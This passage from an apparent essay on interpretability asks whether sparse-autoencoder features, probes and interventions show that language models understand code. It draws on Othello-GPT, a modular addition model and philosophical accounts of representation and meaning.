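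Nanda and colleagues found that the model treats each number as an angle on a circle, with 113 steps to a full turn. Adding two angles automatically subtracts 113 when the sum reaches a full turn, as on a clock. One circle gives only an approximate answer, so the model combines five that turn at different speeds. Only the correct answer scores high on all five. A method for finding and testing features should recover these angles. If it rejected them, researchers would have little reason to trust it when it rejected a feature of a larger model.

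### Interventions that change only the right outputs

An intervention should show that the model uses feature B to predict what a program does. Researchers could take buggy functions without the cue and set B to the value it has on the correct versions. If the model relies on B, it should switch from predicting an error to predicting that the function prints 5. Its answer to how many lines the function has should stay the same, and so should its predictions for a function that divides by zero.

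Researchers should ask the model for the number that the function prints. If they measured the probability of the word "UnboundLocalError" instead, raising A might make that word more likely on a correct function, which would look like a successful intervention on the bug.

The grammar experiments use a similar comparison. In a sentence beginning "The key near the cabinets", changing "key" to "keys" changes the correct verb from "is" to "are", while changing "cabinets" to "cabinet" doesn't. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* builds 32,000 prompts with both kinds of change. A feature that represents the subject's number should change with the first noun but not the second, even though both nouns take the same endings.

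Strong interventions often damage the model more generally. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), strongly suppressing any one of three features ruined the answer to the same prompt about an engine, so the ruined answer provides little evidence of what any of the three represents. Automatic checks can also miss such damage. When the researchers raised one feature in a small Qwen model, only 12.5% of its answers met their standard for intact text, but a detector for degenerate text flagged none of the answers.

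Vasson and colleagues tried to avoid damage by requiring that programs stay correct at the strength chosen for each intervention. That strength was zero for ten of the eleven combinations of model and variable role.

### What would a failure refute?

If B failed these tests, researchers would have to drop its label, but the model might still represent the bug. It could use several narrower features, or a direction that the SAE missed. To refute the broader claim, researchers would need to show that the model can't predict the output of the reversed functions, or that it does so without using the order of the lines. If a well-trained probe on the full activations also failed, that would strengthen the case.

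Success wouldn't rule out every other explanation of B either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the field's deeper problem is non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations can fit the same results equally well. More targeted interventions can rule out some of them. Philosophers also disagree about whether even the correct explanation of a feature would amount to understanding.

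### Is a reliable detector enough?

A code checker can find variables used before assignment in simple functions by keeping a list of the names that have values. It would perform perfectly on the two-by-two test, better than B, but few people would say that it understands programs. B's 75 points therefore shouldn't be enough to show understanding either.

One reply is that the model could use B to predict an output, explain an error or repair the code, as well as to detect the bug. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's requirement that genuine representations have causal powers. A model may not use everything that a probe finds, so *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe's success as an upper limit on the relevant information that the model could be using.

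The philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for saying that a model represents something. Its activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for a task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. *Language Models as Models of Language* matches each condition with a kind of evidence:

- A probe that predicts the property is evidence of information.
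- Worse performance after researchers remove the information is evidence of use.
- Better performance after they correct the activity is evidence of misrepresentation.

Researchers can use B to test for misrepresentation, because it is inactive on 25% of the functions that have the bug but not the cue. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that those functions will run. If turning B on corrected the predictions, B's inactivity would be an error in the model and not just a poor fit with the researchers' label.

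*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects misrepresentation as a condition for representation. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain a model's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything by itself, so a test for representation doesn't need this condition. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes claims less general. This objection matters for B if the model uses the feature to predict outputs but not to repair code, because Harding's account would then support a claim about prediction only.

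Beckmann and Queloz discuss a harder objection, which applies even if the information affects the output. A classifier could find the jet stream in a climate model's simulated winds even if the model has no variable for it, but we wouldn't say that the model understands jet streams. Information about a bug might be present in a language model's activations in the same indirect way.

One test case is Othello-GPT, a small model trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. Its training data included neither pictures of the board nor the rules, but it learned to produce legal moves, even in games that began with an opening missing from that data. Linear probes could read the state of all 64 squares from the model's activations almost perfectly once researchers labelled the discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different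 board, the model chose moves that were legal only on the new board.

Beckmann and Queloz take the simple linear form of the model's board features, and the effect of changing those features on its moves, as evidence that the model represents the board. The effect on moves is not enough to answer the objection, since changing the winds that make up a jet stream would also change a climate forecast. The linear form helps because the model has a separate, readable direction for each state of each square. They also found that the directions for neighbouring squares lie near one another, as the squares do on the board. This is weaker evidence because a similar but much less orderly pattern had appeared in probes trained on random projections of the moves.

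### Can mechanisms indicate grades of understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding consists in grasping connections, and that a model can grasp them to different degrees. Their best argument is that very different mechanisms can produce the same answers. The standard extreme example in philosophy is Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that gives intelligent answers by looking them up in an enormous table. The modular addition model was close to such a table before its accuracy on new sums rose. Afterwards it had a procedure that works for any pair of numbers in its range. Beckmann and Queloz count having such a procedure as principled understanding, the highest of their three levels.

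On this view, B could be evidence of a modest degree of understanding. If B were active on the bug in many languages, it would fit the first level, which requires one representation for different appearances of the same thing. The second level would require the model to track which variables have values as it reads a particular program. The third would require a general procedure for doing so in any program, and a single feature couldn't show that the model has one.

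The most serious difficulty is that a model may have a good mechanism but not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, from memorized text to general procedures. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the final moves of a game, possibly because simple rules take less computation when few squares are left. Researchers also found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument, but mechanisms that respond to the argument's content can override it. The model is less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible premises, such as "All apples are vegetations".

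Even if the model used B correctly on 400 test functions, it might still rely on comments and familiar names in ordinary code. People use shortcuts too, so this alone seems a weak reason to deny that the model understands. But Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can also notice their shortcuts and override them in favour of a simpler general explanation, and that language models seem to lack such central control. They conclude that models can understand in a precise sense without deserving the trust we would give a person who answered equally well.

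Researchers could measure how often the model depends on the feature when it processes ordinary programs, including those where a misleading comment points to the wrong answer. That rate would be more useful than a yes-or-no verdict about the model as a whole.

### Does a feature have meaning on its own?

Both of the previous views assume that researchers can say what B represents by studying B alone. Holists about meaning would question this, because they hold that an expression's meaning depends partly on its relations to other expressions.

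Grindrod (2026) argues in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that language models fit a holist picture, in which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words, because they place words with similar meanings close together. A word can have the same meaning in two models with different numbers of dimensions if its nearest neighbours are the same in both. Sparse auto-encoders (SAEs) seem to support the opposite view, that "king" gets its meaning by combining independent features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

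Grindrod's best argument against that suggestion is an analogy. Suppose someone prints each English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts every sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and many words could be rebuilt from a small set of them. But a column isn't part of a word's meaning. In the same way, an SAE can rebuild a model's activity from features that aren't the basic parts of any meaning.

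The features often don't look like basic parts. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, Grindrod finds four main features: one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one associated with the first person, and one for verbs about the body. The feature for "grow" already carries most of the word's meaning. Features in larger SAEs may be even less basic. A small SAE might have features for red, blue, circle and square, while a larger one has a feature for blue squares, because using one feature instead of two is sparser. Grindrod concludes that features are meaningful units on the same level as words and belong to the same network of similarities.

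This affects how B should be labeled, though Grindrod doesn't apply it to tests of understanding. If a larger SAE had a separate feature for names that never receive a value, B might be active only when the assignment comes too late. The right label for B would then depend on which other features the SAE has, as the splitting of the San Francisco feature also suggests.

An atomist, who holds that each unit has its meaning independently, could reply that researchers can measure B's activity in all four groups without knowing about its neighbours. Grindrod acknowledges that SAEs encourage this view, since they produce a flat list of directions that researchers label one by one. The reply works for predicting when B is active, but it is less convincing as an account of what B means, because two features could be active on the same test functions and have different effects on the rest of the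 model.

Holism also has a problem. There is another direction between any two, so its network of features would need infinitely many members unless most directions have no meaning. Grindrod relies on the intuition that nothing meaningful lies halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. Researchers could check such cases by finding what activates the directions in between. They could also run the two-by-two test on B's nearest neighbours to find where B's label should end and the next one begin.
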